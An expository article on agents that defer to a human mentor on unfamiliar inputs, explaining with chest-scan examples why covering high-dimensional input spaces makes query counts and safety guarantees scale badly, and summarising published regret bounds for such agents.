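# Why deferring on unfamiliar inputs gets harder as input dimension grows

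## The rule and the terms needed to analyse it

An AI agent that defers on unfamiliar inputs acts alone when a situation resembles ones it already knows. Otherwise it asks a person, such as a doctor overseeing diagnostic software or a driver ready to take over an autonomous car. The rule works only if the agent can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This gets harder as the dimension of the inputs grows, where dimension is roughly the number of values needed to describe one input. With more dimensions, the agent may need to ask exponentially more questions before most situations count as familiar, and its measurements of unfamiliarity become less trustworthy.

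By 1970, Chow and Hellman were already studying classifiers that could decline to answer, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Declining is called abstention. A system that can abstain pairs a predictor, which proposes an answer, with a rejector, which decides whether to release it. Under the rule for agents, a mentor also answers the declined cases, and the agent keeps the answers. Each request for help is called a query.

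### Why an agent would ask

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees learn by trying every kind of behaviour and seeing what works. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes sense only if the agent can recover from any error. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They give the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no experience that would help it distinguish the two, so no algorithm can guarantee a good choice.

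Plaut and colleagues argue that even if an agent is trained in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, a sufficiently general agent will still meet situations in the world that the laboratory did not contain. Telling the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic requires somebody to know this for every situation, whereas a mentor only has to know what to do in the situations that come up.

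### The procedure

Suppose an AI reads chest scans at a hospital and can pass any case to a doctor. Plaut and colleagues analyse a version of the rule in which each case proceeds as follows.

1. The agent receives an input, here a scan.
2. It works out what it would do if left alone, for instance "no follow-up needed".
3. It computes a novelty score: the distance from this scan to the nearest stored scan on which the doctor chose that same action.
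4. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out its proposal.
5. If the score is higher, the agent queries the doctor, does what the doctor would do, and stores the scan together with the answer.

The words "that same action" in step 3 matter. A very similar scan on which the doctor ordered a biopsy gives no support for sending the patient home. The store starts empty, so the first scan always triggers a query, and each stored answer then makes a small region around it familiar for that action. (The full algorithm also queries on a random share of cases, familiar ones included, so that the agent's proposals keep improving.)

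The novelty score need not be a distance to stored cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the general pattern, in which a function turns each input into a single number and comparing that number with a threshold determines whether the input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning from a different source than the training data. Such a detector only flags inputs, whereas the agent also stores cases in step 5, which lets it need less help over time.

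### One scan, three descriptions

Suppose first that the agent receives one number per scan, the diameter of the largest nodule (a spot in the lung). This measure is crude but helps predict cancer. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a British screening study in which the probability of cancer within two years was 22.1% for nodules of at least 300 cubic millimetres, about 8 mm across if round, and 1.3% for nodules of 100 to 300 cubic millimetres. With only the diameter, each scan is a point on a line, and if the threshold is half a millimetre, thirty well-placed answers make every diameter from 0 to 30 mm familiar.

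Doctors consider more than a nodule's diameter. The Brock model, a formula for estimating whether a nodule found in screening is malignant, takes nine inputs: the patient's age, sex, family history and emphysema, and the nodule's size, type, location, spiky edges and the number of other nodules. If we add the nodule's growth since the last scan, each case becomes a list of ten numbers. Two patients with 6 mm nodules, identical when described by diameter alone, may now be far apart.

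The third description is the image itself. A widely used public collection of chest X-rays stores each one as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 1,048,576 numbers. The nodule occupies very little of that. In a subset on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings, the median box around a nodule measured about 45 by 45 pixels, or 0.19% of the picture, according to Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. (The Brock model and the cancer rates above come from CT, which produces a stack of such pictures and so even more numbers.)

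The ambient dimension, written n, is how many numbers make up the input in the form the agent receives. It is 1 in the first description, 10 in the second and about a million in the third. It depends partly on how the input is recorded. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) reports that the same X-rays had 3,000 by 2,000 pixels before their publishers shrank them. Shrinking them reduced n from six million to about one million, although the images still showed the same chests.

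The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent ways in which the inputs that actually occur can vary. Almost every possible arrangement of a million grey values looks like static. Real chest X-rays differ in factors such as the patient's build, the exposure and the state of the lungs, and a moderate number of such factors largely determine the pixels. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Konz, Gu and colleagues, 2022) estimated k at about 20 for one large chest X-ray collection and 43 for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Resizing the images hardly changed the estimates, as expected if k is a property of the data rather than the file format.

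Neither number measures how complicated the mentor's behaviour is. A doctor who orders follow-up whenever the nodule exceeds some fixed size has a very simple policy, even if the scans arrive as a million pixels. The usual measure of complexity here is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of two-valued rules can label in every possible way. For the class "follow up if the diameter exceeds c", with c free to vary, d is 1. A single nodule can get either label, depending on c, but no c flags the smaller of two nodules and clears the larger.

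### Distance, and what it depends on

If each input is a single number, the distance between two inputs is the difference between them. If each input has several numbers, the usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Even with ten measurements, someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as a millimetre of diameter.

When novelty is measured by distance between pixel values, a slight change in exposure can count as more novel than a possible tumour. A nodule that brightens a 45-by-45 patch by 20 grey levels (out of about 255) moves the image by a distance of 900. Brightening the entire image by one grey level, which no radiologist would notice, moves it by 1,024.

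Designers therefore often compute distances on a compressed encoding produced by a neural network, but the encoding can miss differences between inputs. Muthyala and colleagues altered tiny patches of chest X-rays and tested whether a simple classifier could detect the change from the network's summary of the whole image. For five widely used networks, it did barely better than chance. The same kind of classifier was almost perfect when given the network's internal values for just the altered region. Two scans can therefore be practically indistinguishable in one encoding and clearly different in another, even when both encodings come from the same pass through one network.

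### What similarity is supposed to guarantee

A small distance is useful only if it means that the doctor's answer carries over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn this into an assumption that they call local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a on input x avoids catastrophe. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

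|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side compares what the doctor would do in the current case with applying what the doctor did in another case. The right side is the distance between the two cases times a constant L. If L were 0.01 per millimetre, using the doctor's answer for a 3 mm spot on a 3.1 mm spot would reduce safety by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The doctor's action may still change abruptly at some size, as long as both actions are about equally safe near that size.

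Whenever the agent acts without asking, some stored case with the same action lies within the threshold distance, so the loss from a mistake is at most L times the threshold. Halving the threshold halves that bound and also shrinks the region that each answer makes familiar.

Plaut and colleagues use the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots to show how the assumption can break. Two such spots probably carry similar cancer risk. But if the risk jumped for anything over 3 mm, an encoding that records size as a single number would place two very different cases close together, and local generalization could fail. Plaut and colleagues respond that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. For instance, one could add a second number that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it, which would put the spots slightly more than one unit apart instead of a tenth.

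Adding the second number rescues the assumption, but whoever adds it must already know that 3 mm matters, which is the sort of thing the agent was meant to learn from the doctor. Plaut and colleagues weaken the requirement. Their agent only has to compute how far the current input is from stored ones, without knowing the encoding or L. They also concede that computing this distance perfectly amounts to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has.

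### Two ways to fail, two things to want

The rule can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a query on a familiar input that the agent would have handled correctly because it was familiar. A missed novelty is an unfamiliar input on which the agent acts without asking. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. When the cases that need a doctor are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector are false.

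In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a program that outlines the liver in CT scans. The detectors were meant to flag bad outlines rather than unfamiliar scans, but missed cases and false alarms are counted the same way. The program failed on 13 of 400 scans from their own hospital. A detector based on the program's own confidence caught 7 of the 13 failures and also flagged about 77 good outlines. The best detector, which measured disagreement among five copies of the program, caught all 13 and flagged about 46 good outlines.

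People want the rule to keep the agent safe while its query rate, the share of steps on which it asks its mentor, falls. Each goal is trivial alone, since an agent can be as safe as its mentor by always asking, or have a query rate of zero by never asking.

Regret, the standard measure of performance, is how much worse the agent does than a comparison policy, here usually the mentor's. If the doctor would have handled 9,990 of 10,000 scans well and the agent handled 9,960, its regret is 30, or 0.003 per scan. Average regret that shrinks towards zero is enough for ordinary errors but not for irreparable ones, because small risks compound. A 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster on each scan leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over a thousand scans. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total gap between mentor and agent over the whole run to approach zero as the run gets longer.

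The number of queries must be sublinear in time, meaning that the query rate falls to zero as time goes on. An agent that asks 100 times in its first 10,000 cases and 1,000 times in its first million fits this pattern, because its rate drops from 1% to 0.1% even though the total keeps rising. An agent that asks in about 5% of cases forever doesn't meet the requirement, because its rate never falls. A sublinear query rate can still fall very slowly. If the number of queries after T cases is T to the power 0.99, the doctor has answered about 870,000 of the first million cases.

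### New, uncertain and dangerous

The procedure tests whether an input is new. People often want it to catch inputs that are uncertain or dangerous, but in practice an input can have any one of these three properties without the others.

A scan from an unfamiliar hospital is a new input. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026) warns that a model trained at one large cancer centre may lose much of its accuracy in a community hospital with different scanners and patients. But a model can also work well on scans from new hospitals. Bennett and colleagues also ran their liver program on 100 scans from 69 sites in seven countries, and expert readers rated the outlines as highly as those from the home hospital (4.49 against 4.47 out of 5). The program failed on only five scans, so an agent that asked about every scan from an outside site would have sent 95 to a doctor unnecessarily.

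An agent can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a round 9 mm nodule of a kind it has seen thousands of times. If about one in five such nodules is cancerous, another thousand examples will not settle whether the next one is. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such cases ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies when an input is too unlike the training data. An agent can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane shares the feature the classifier uses to separate the two. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would not ask about the airplane.

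A large nodule with spiky edges is dangerous because sending the patient home could mean losing the chance of a cure. It may also be familiar, and the agent may be quite sure what to do. The rule then lets the agent act alone, however high the stakes. The earlier answer on a similar scan protects the patient, but that protection depends on how reliable the doctor who gave the answer was and how well the distance measures similarity between scans.

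## How many questions it takes to cover a space of inputs

Thirty answers were enough to make every nodule diameter familiar, but a diameter is a single number, so that input has only one dimension. As the dimension grows, the share of possible inputs that one answer covers shrinks exponentially.

### Covering and packing

The inputs within the threshold distance r of a given input form a ball of radius r. On a line the ball is an interval of length 2r, in a plane it is a disc, and the same definition works in n dimensions.

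The covering number of a set of inputs is the smallest number of balls of radius r, centred on points of the set, that together contain the set. For diameters from 0 to 30 mm and r = 0.5 mm, it is 30, since each ball is an interval 1 mm long. The packing number is the largest number of points in the set that are all more than r apart. For the same diameters and r, it is 60, since 61 points would have 60 gaps of more than 0.5 mm between them, which add up to more than 30 mm.

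The covering number at r is never larger than the packing number at r. When no more points can be added to a packing, every input lies within r of a packed point (otherwise that input could be added), so balls of radius r around the packed points cover the set. The packing number at 2r is in turn at most the covering number at r, because a ball of radius r can't contain two points more than 2r apart.

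The covering and packing numbers limit how often an agent asks. Take a simple agent that queries whenever no earlier query lies within r of the current input, and otherwise copies the nearest answer. Each new query is more than r from all the earlier ones, so the queries form a packing, and their total cannot exceed the packing number. The agent is finished asking only when its queries cover the whole set, which takes at least as many queries as the covering number. With diameters alone, the agent asks between 30 and 60 questions in total, depending on the order in which the scans arrive. If the diameters are drawn uniformly at random, it asks about 45, and if the first sixty diameters are all more than r apart, it asks all 60.

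The hospital procedure needs somewhat more queries, because it also requires the nearby stored case to have the same action as the agent's proposal. When the proposal was right, the query adds a case more than r from every stored case with that action, so the number of such queries is at most the packing number times the number of actions. There are also queries where the proposal was wrong, and their number depends on how fast the agent learns the doctor's policy.

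### Comparing volumes

Suppose the possible inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and r is less than 1. Halving the side of a square leaves a quarter of its area, and halving the side of a cube leaves an eighth of its volume. In general, shrinking a shape by a factor r multiplies its volume by rⁿ, so each small ball has rⁿ times the volume of the large one. If N small balls cover the large ball, their volumes must add up to at least its volume. So N · rⁿ ≥ 1, or

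N ≥ (1/r)ⁿ

For an upper limit, take any M points in the large ball that are all more than r apart, and draw a ball of radius r/2 around each. These balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. So M · (r/2)ⁿ ≤ (1 + r/2)ⁿ, which gives

M ≤ (1 + 2/r)ⁿ

Since the covering number is at most the packing number, both lie between the two bounds. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2026) is a standard textbook treatment. The lecture notes *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) show that the volume argument works for any norm, meaning any measure of length that scales in the usual way, such as the largest difference in a single coordinate. Replacing Euclidean distance with another norm therefore doesn't remove the exponent n.

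For r = 0.1, the bounds are 10ⁿ and 21ⁿ. In ten dimensions, that is between 10 billion and about 17 trillion questions, and even the lower figure is far more than any mentor could answer.

Inputs are more often lists of numbers, each with its own range. If the designer rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a cube instead of a ball. Cutting each side into ten equal parts divides the cube into cells of side 0.1.

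| Dimensions | Cells of side 0.1 | Longest distance inside a cell | Balls of radius 0.1 needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.14 | 32 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 4 × 10¹³⁹ |

An agent that asks once per cell needs as many questions as there are cells, in this case 10¹⁰⁰. Recording which cell an input belongs to takes only 333 bits, about as much as 42 characters of text.

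In a hundred dimensions, asking one question per cell doesn't keep the distances small, because two inputs in the same cell can differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, which puts them a Euclidean distance of 1 apart. To have a question within 0.1 of every input, an agent must cover the space with balls of radius 0.1, and it needs at least 10³⁹ times as many balls as there are cells. Chen and Wang calculate that in n dimensions, covering a cube of side 2 takes roughly (√n)ⁿ times as many balls as covering the ball that just fits inside it. Most of the cube's volume lies outside that ball, towards the corners.

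### From thirty questions to a number with a million digits

In the hospital's second description, each case is a list of ten numbers: the nine inputs of the Brock model and the nodule's growth. Dividing each number's range into ten bands gives 10¹⁰ cells. A doctor who answered 50 questions a day would need about 550,000 years to answer one for every cell.

This overstates the problem, because several of the ten numbers can take only a few values. Sex, family history, emphysema, spiky edges and whether the nodule is in an upper lobe have two values each, and nodule type has three. That makes 96 combinations. Age, size, growth and the number of nodules, in ten bands each, make another 10,000. The total is 960,000 cells, and the same doctor would need about 53 years to answer one question for each. A large hospital network could conceivably collect that many answers. But the bands are wide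 (one of them puts a 6.1 mm nodule together with one of 8.9 mm), and using twenty bands for each of these four measurements would multiply the number of cells by 16.

For the image of 1,048,576 pixels, ten grey bands per pixel give 10 to the power 1,048,576 cells. Even if each pixel were only dark or light, the number of possible pictures would have more than 315,000 digits. Almost none of these pictures could come from an X-ray machine, so the count is a poor guide to how many questions real scans would require.

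### The chance of a near repeat

An agent could save its mentor a lot of work without covering the whole space if new inputs often fell close to old ones. A new input is familiar only if it lands in one of the N balls of radius r around earlier queries. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, which has volume 1, the chance of this is at most N times the volume of one ball. The chance is below this bound if the balls overlap or extend outside the cube.

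In n = 20 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has volume π¹⁰/10!, or about 0.026. Shrinking the radius to r = 0.1 multiplies this by 10⁻²⁰, which leaves 2.6 × 10⁻²². If N is one billion, the balls fill at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of the cube, so after a billion answers the chance that the next input is familiar is less than one in three trillion.

Adding up these chances over the agent's first billion inputs gives a probability of at most about 0.013% that it has skipped even one question. The agent would need at least 2 × 10²¹ stored answers for the chance of a familiar input to reach one half. Its query rate does eventually fall to zero, as sublinear querying requires, but it stays at practically 100% for any number of inputs the agent could actually receive.

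### What a looser threshold buys

Raising r reduces how often the agent has to ask. Doubling it multiplies the volume of each ball by 2ⁿ, about a million when n is 20. With a billion stored answers, the chance of a near repeat is then at most one in 3.7 million at r = 0.2 and at most 28% at r = 0.4, so the agent still asks about at least 72% of its inputs at four times the original threshold.

Copying answers from more distant cases is less safe. Under Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalization, copying an answer from a case at distance r can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by as much as L · r. If L is 1, the maximum reduction on a single input rises from 10 percentage points at r = 0.1 to 40 points at r = 0.4. At r = 0.4, the guarantee is nearly worthless, and the agent still asks most of the time.

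It is more natural to begin with the loss one can accept, written ε, and work out the number of questions. The threshold must then be ε/L, and covering the unit ball takes at least

(L/ε)ⁿ

questions. Making each unassisted action ten times safer multiplies this minimum by 10 in one dimension and by 10²⁰ in twenty.

The trade-off gets worse over long runs. With a fixed threshold, every unassisted action may carry the same small risk, so the total risk can keep growing, and it has to be limited when errors are irreparable. Suppose an agent that sees only diameters, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has to keep its total loss over a million scans below 1%. If L is 1 and nothing rules out a mistake on every scan, r must be 10⁻⁸. Covering the scale then takes 50 million questions, fifty times the number of scans. So even in one dimension, covering alone cannot give both safety and independence over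 a long run. Guaranteeing both requires some reason to expect that most of the agent's unassisted actions will be right.

A similar trade-off appears when a machine copies an expert from recorded demonstrations and cannot ask anything. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) studies controllers whose output can change only at a limited rate as the state changes. Let α be that limit for the learned controller and α* the limit for the expert's. If every state in a region is within distance δ of a demonstration, the two controllers' outputs differ by at most (α + α*)δ plus the learned controller's error on the training data. This is because, between a state and its nearest demonstration, the learned controller's output changes by at most αδ and the expert's by at most α*δ. The paper's first simulated vehicle has a state of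 four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, so halving δ takes about 16 times as many demonstrations to fill the region. In twenty dimensions, it would take about a million times as many.

### What the counts assume

These figures depend on three assumptions, each of which can be relaxed: the inputs are spread over the whole space, the agent knows nothing beforehand, and it can generalize from one input to another only when the two are close together.

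Real inputs tend to cluster in some regions and leave others empty. Suppose the agent asks once per cell and the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, however uneven. A cell that receives a share p of the inputs is still unvisited after m of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. It therefore adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the chance that the next input falls in an unvisited cell, and this product is at most about 0.37/m for any p. With C cells, the agent's query rate after m inputs is therefore at most about 0.37 · C/m. For the 960,000 cells of the hospital's list, this limit is about 3.5% after ten million scans. When C is 10²⁰, the limit is above 100% at any realistic m, but the actual rate may still be low if nearly all the inputs fall into a few thousand cells.

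Inputs may also lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space around them, which lowers the exponent. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, give a bound of this type for a learner that sees what happens to an expert but not the expert's actions. When the environment and the expert's policy both vary smoothly, the number of practice runs that suffices grows roughly as (1/ε)ᶜ⁺², where ε sets the allowed error. The covering dimension c is the smallest exponent for which (1/r)ᶜ balls of radius r are enough to cover the space of observations, for every r. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 8 if c is 1, and by about four million if c is 20. Sun and colleagues point out that c can be much smaller than the number of coordinates in an observation.

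Knowing which measurements matter helps far more than having a large store of answered cases. The agent with a billion answers shows that such a store may achieve little by itself. If a hospital could establish that only diameter and growth affect the right decision, the space described by ten numbers would shrink from 10¹⁰ cells to 100. But a measurement that is irrelevant to almost every patient may be decisive for a few.

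If nearness is the only link between cases, a better way of deciding when to ask would not help much. Suppose every input lies on a grid whose points are 1/L apart. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is between 0 and 1, so two actions can never differ in safety by more than 1. Local generalization allows a difference of at least 1 between any two grid points, so it rules out nothing, and the doctor's actions could form any pattern. If a coin flip had decided between two actions at each point, an agent that knew the answers for half the grid would still be wrong on about half of the rest, however it had chosen its questions. With L = 9 and coordinates from 0 to 1, the grid has 10ⁿ points.

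The agent can need far fewer questions if it knows something about the form of the doctor's policy. Suppose it knows that the doctor orders follow-up whenever the diameter exceeds some cutoff between 0 and 30 mm. If it can choose which diameters to ask about, it can start at 15 mm and halve the remaining range with every answer. After six questions, it would know the cutoff to within half a millimetre, and six would still be enough if each scan came with a million other numbers.

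## What has been proved about agents that ask a mentor

An agent that knows the doctor uses a single cutoff can find that cutoff with six questions if it can choose which diameters to ask about. An agent at work must take inputs in the order they arrive, and it acts on many of them while it is still learning. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved what such an agent can and cannot guarantee with a mentor's help.

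### An agent that never sees the risk

The model covers a run of T steps. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or queries the mentor, who follows a fixed policy. The payoff of a step is the chance that it passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run without one. This works even if the risks at different steps are related, because each payoff is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 96%, the regret is 0.03.

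In standard models of learning from a stream of inputs, the objective is the sum of the payoffs, and the agent learns the correct action after every step. Here the agent learns the mentor's action only when it asks, and it never observes a payoff. In reality, too, one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. If a patient comes to no harm, that outcome does not show whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten million. Since the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the payoffs, a guarantee for the algorithm holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

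The mentor may be imperfect, but low regret then gives less assurance that the agent is safe. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, an equally dangerous agent has regret near zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

The regret is supposed to approach zero as the run length T grows. This means that an agent set up for a longer run has stricter settings from the first step, not that the accumulated risk shrinks during a run.

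### One dimension can be enough to fail

Plaut and colleagues first prove that no algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries can succeed with every mentor, because its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. With some mentors who never cause a catastrophe, the agent will almost certainly cause one. The inputs in the proof are single numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

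The proof divides the interval into f equal sections and uses a coin flip in each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about the right action in any other.

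With too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. With as many sections as steps, wrong actions would add too little risk. If L is 1, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore sets the number of sections, f, to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which lies between these extremes.

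Suppose the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, so f is about 31,600. More than 30,600 sections contain no query, so the agent has to guess on about 97% of its inputs, and half of its guesses are wrong. With L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of about 8 in a million. Over some 484,000 wrong actions, the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 10,000 queries in 100 million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

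The problem can therefore be hard even when inputs have only one dimension (n = 1). The difficulty here comes from the mentor's policy, which can switch tens of thousands of times along a line. The set of policies in the construction has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as T does.

### Two actions and one cutoff

A reasonable doctor's decision would not flip 30,000 times between 0 and 30 mm. Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that works when the mentor's policy consists of at most K segments, each with a single action, such as a cutoff rule, which has two.

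The algorithm divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, where g is a number chosen in advance. It asks about the first input in each bucket and copies that answer for later inputs there. Once a bucket has received T/g inputs, the algorithm splits it in half, and a half gets its own query when the next input arrives in it. Copying can go wrong only in a bucket that contains a switch between actions. If many inputs fall into such a bucket, it keeps splitting, and each split halves the largest possible loss per mistake. For inputs between 0 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 5g queries, and the regret is at most

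2LKT / g²

These bounds hold for any order of inputs and have no hidden constants. With diameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and L = 1, the agent that had to keep its total loss over a million scans below 1% would have needed 50 million questions using covering alone. If the doctor uses a single cutoff, setting g = 20,000 limits the loss to 1%, and the agent asks at most 100,000 questions.

### A learned policy with a novelty check

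For inputs with more dimensions, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. They also need one of two other conditions.

The first condition is that the policy class has a finite VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth. Inputs are σ-smooth if no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. If the reference is uniform and σ is 0.1, an input has at most a 10% chance of landing in a region that makes up 1% of the space. Smoothness stops an opponent from placing every input exactly where the remaining policies disagree.

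The alternative is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by picking the inputs one by one. The inputs can then be arbitrary, but few classes qualify. Even the class of single cutoffs has infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick a diameter within the range still in doubt and declare the learner's answer wrong.

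The hospital procedure left open where the agent's proposals come from. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues spell out a complete version for two actions:

1. Before the run, the agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that contains a close match for each member. All of them start with the same weight.
2. When an input arrives, the agent draws a policy at random, with probabilities given by the weights. That policy's action becomes the proposal.
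3. The agent applies the novelty check from the hospital procedure and queries the mentor if no stored case with the proposed action is close enough.
4. At a fixed random rate, it also queries the mentor as a check, whether or not the input is familiar. After each check, it divides the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by e, about 2.7.
5. If it has not asked for either reason, it carries out its proposal.

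The random checks limit how often the agent is wrong, and the novelty check limits the loss from each error. The total expected loss is at most the expected number of wrong proposals times L times the threshold.

The packing number alone doesn't limit the number of novelty queries, because a wrong proposal can trigger a query right next to a stored case. Suppose the store contains a 6 mm nodule for which the doctor ordered follow-up. A 6.01 mm nodule arrives, and the agent wrongly proposes sending the patient home. If no nearby stored case supports that action, the agent asks the doctor, even though it has stored an almost identical case. The same can happen at 6.02 mm, so similar cases can keep triggering queries as long as the proposals are wrong.

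The proof therefore counts these extra queries separately. They can't outnumber the wrong proposals, which the random checks keep down.

### The bounds in numbers

Plaut and colleagues set the threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)) and the expected number of random checks to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Write D for the diameter of the inputs, meaning the largest distance between any two of them. With two actions and smooth inputs, the expected number of queries is then at most of the order of

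T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

and the total expected loss is at most of the order of

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

The dimension n affects how large the threshold must be. There can be about (D/threshold)ⁿ novelty queries with correct proposals, and this number has to stay well below T. The threshold therefore has to be larger in high dimensions, which makes each mistake more harmful. The agent must then make fewer mistakes, so it has to check its proposals more often.

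If we ignore the constants and the factor in brackets, the query rate is T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| n | Threshold at T = one million | Query rate at T = one million | Steps needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

In practice, the algorithm can't query the mentor less often than this, because its random checks alone occur at these rates. It also queries the mentor about unfamiliar inputs.

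The novelty check also protects the agent less as n grows. If L is 1, a mistake can reduce safety by at most 0.1 percentage points when n is 1, 28 points when n is 10 and 87 points when n is 100. The bound on the total loss also contains the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), so it weakens in step with the query rate. With L, d and σ all equal to 1 and constants ignored, the bound for a million steps is about 47% in one dimension. In ten dimensions it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

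The term Dⁿ further weakens the bound as n grows. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the diameter D can be as large as √n, so Dⁿ can reach 100,000 for n = 10 and 10¹⁰⁰ for n = 100. The constant in the proof also contains a factor of 3ⁿ. For ten coordinates and the largest possible diameter, the bound on novelty queries stays above T until T exceeds 10⁸⁸, so it allows the agent to ask at every step until then. Measuring distances in larger units would reduce D but raise L by the same factor.

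The complexity of the mentor's policy, d, affects these bounds much less than the input dimension, n. Doubling d at most doubles the bounds, whereas n appears in the exponent. But d greatly affects computing time. For a million steps, the list of policies may have 41 million entries if d is 1 and about 10⁷⁶ if d is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The settings also trade off safety and independence. In one dimension, the 2024 version by Plaut and colleagues has a query rate of about 10% after a million steps instead of 3%, again ignoring constants, but the corresponding factor in its loss bound is 1% instead of 3%.

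### What the guarantees leave out

Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and they attribute the exponent in those bounds to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. They expect that data collected before the run could improve the bounds considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the entire space. For example, a hospital could start with its archive of past scans and decisions. How much this helps depends on how closely new scans resemble archived ones.

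The proofs assume perfect distance measurements, so they don't allow for a detector that misses an unfamiliar input. If the detector wrongly classifies such an input as similar to an earlier one, the agent may take an action that is certain to end in catastrophe, and the bound on its total loss no longer applies.

Local generalization can't simply be dropped either. Plaut and colleagues consider payoffs under which every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, so the agent must make no mistakes. They prove that no agent can achieve this with sublinearly many queries, even in one dimension with smooth inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

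The main theorem of the 2025 paper covers agents whose actions affect which inputs they see next and who also have to earn rewards. Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with a small enough loss in the catastrophe model also earns nearly as much as the mentor. At each step, the algorithm and the mentor are almost equally likely to be in any given situation, so their expected rewards are close. Over T steps, the gaps add up to a total of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from the factors for L, d and σ.

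Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinitely many situations in which every error is recoverable. This suggests that the near-linear growth comes from the dimension rather than from the possibility of unrecoverable errors. Earlier guarantees for agents with mentors avoided this growth by assuming finitely many situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

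### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too many agents for people to supervise. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only abstain or commit to a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

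The origin is an input that represents a completely familiar situation, where committing is beneficial. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so potential losses grow as inputs become less familiar. The agent's regret is the total reward it misses by not making the better choice at every step.

Liaw and Plaut prove two limits on what such an agent can do. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, but an algorithm that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret. This happens when committing at distance r from the origin earns 1 − L·r and remote inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite.

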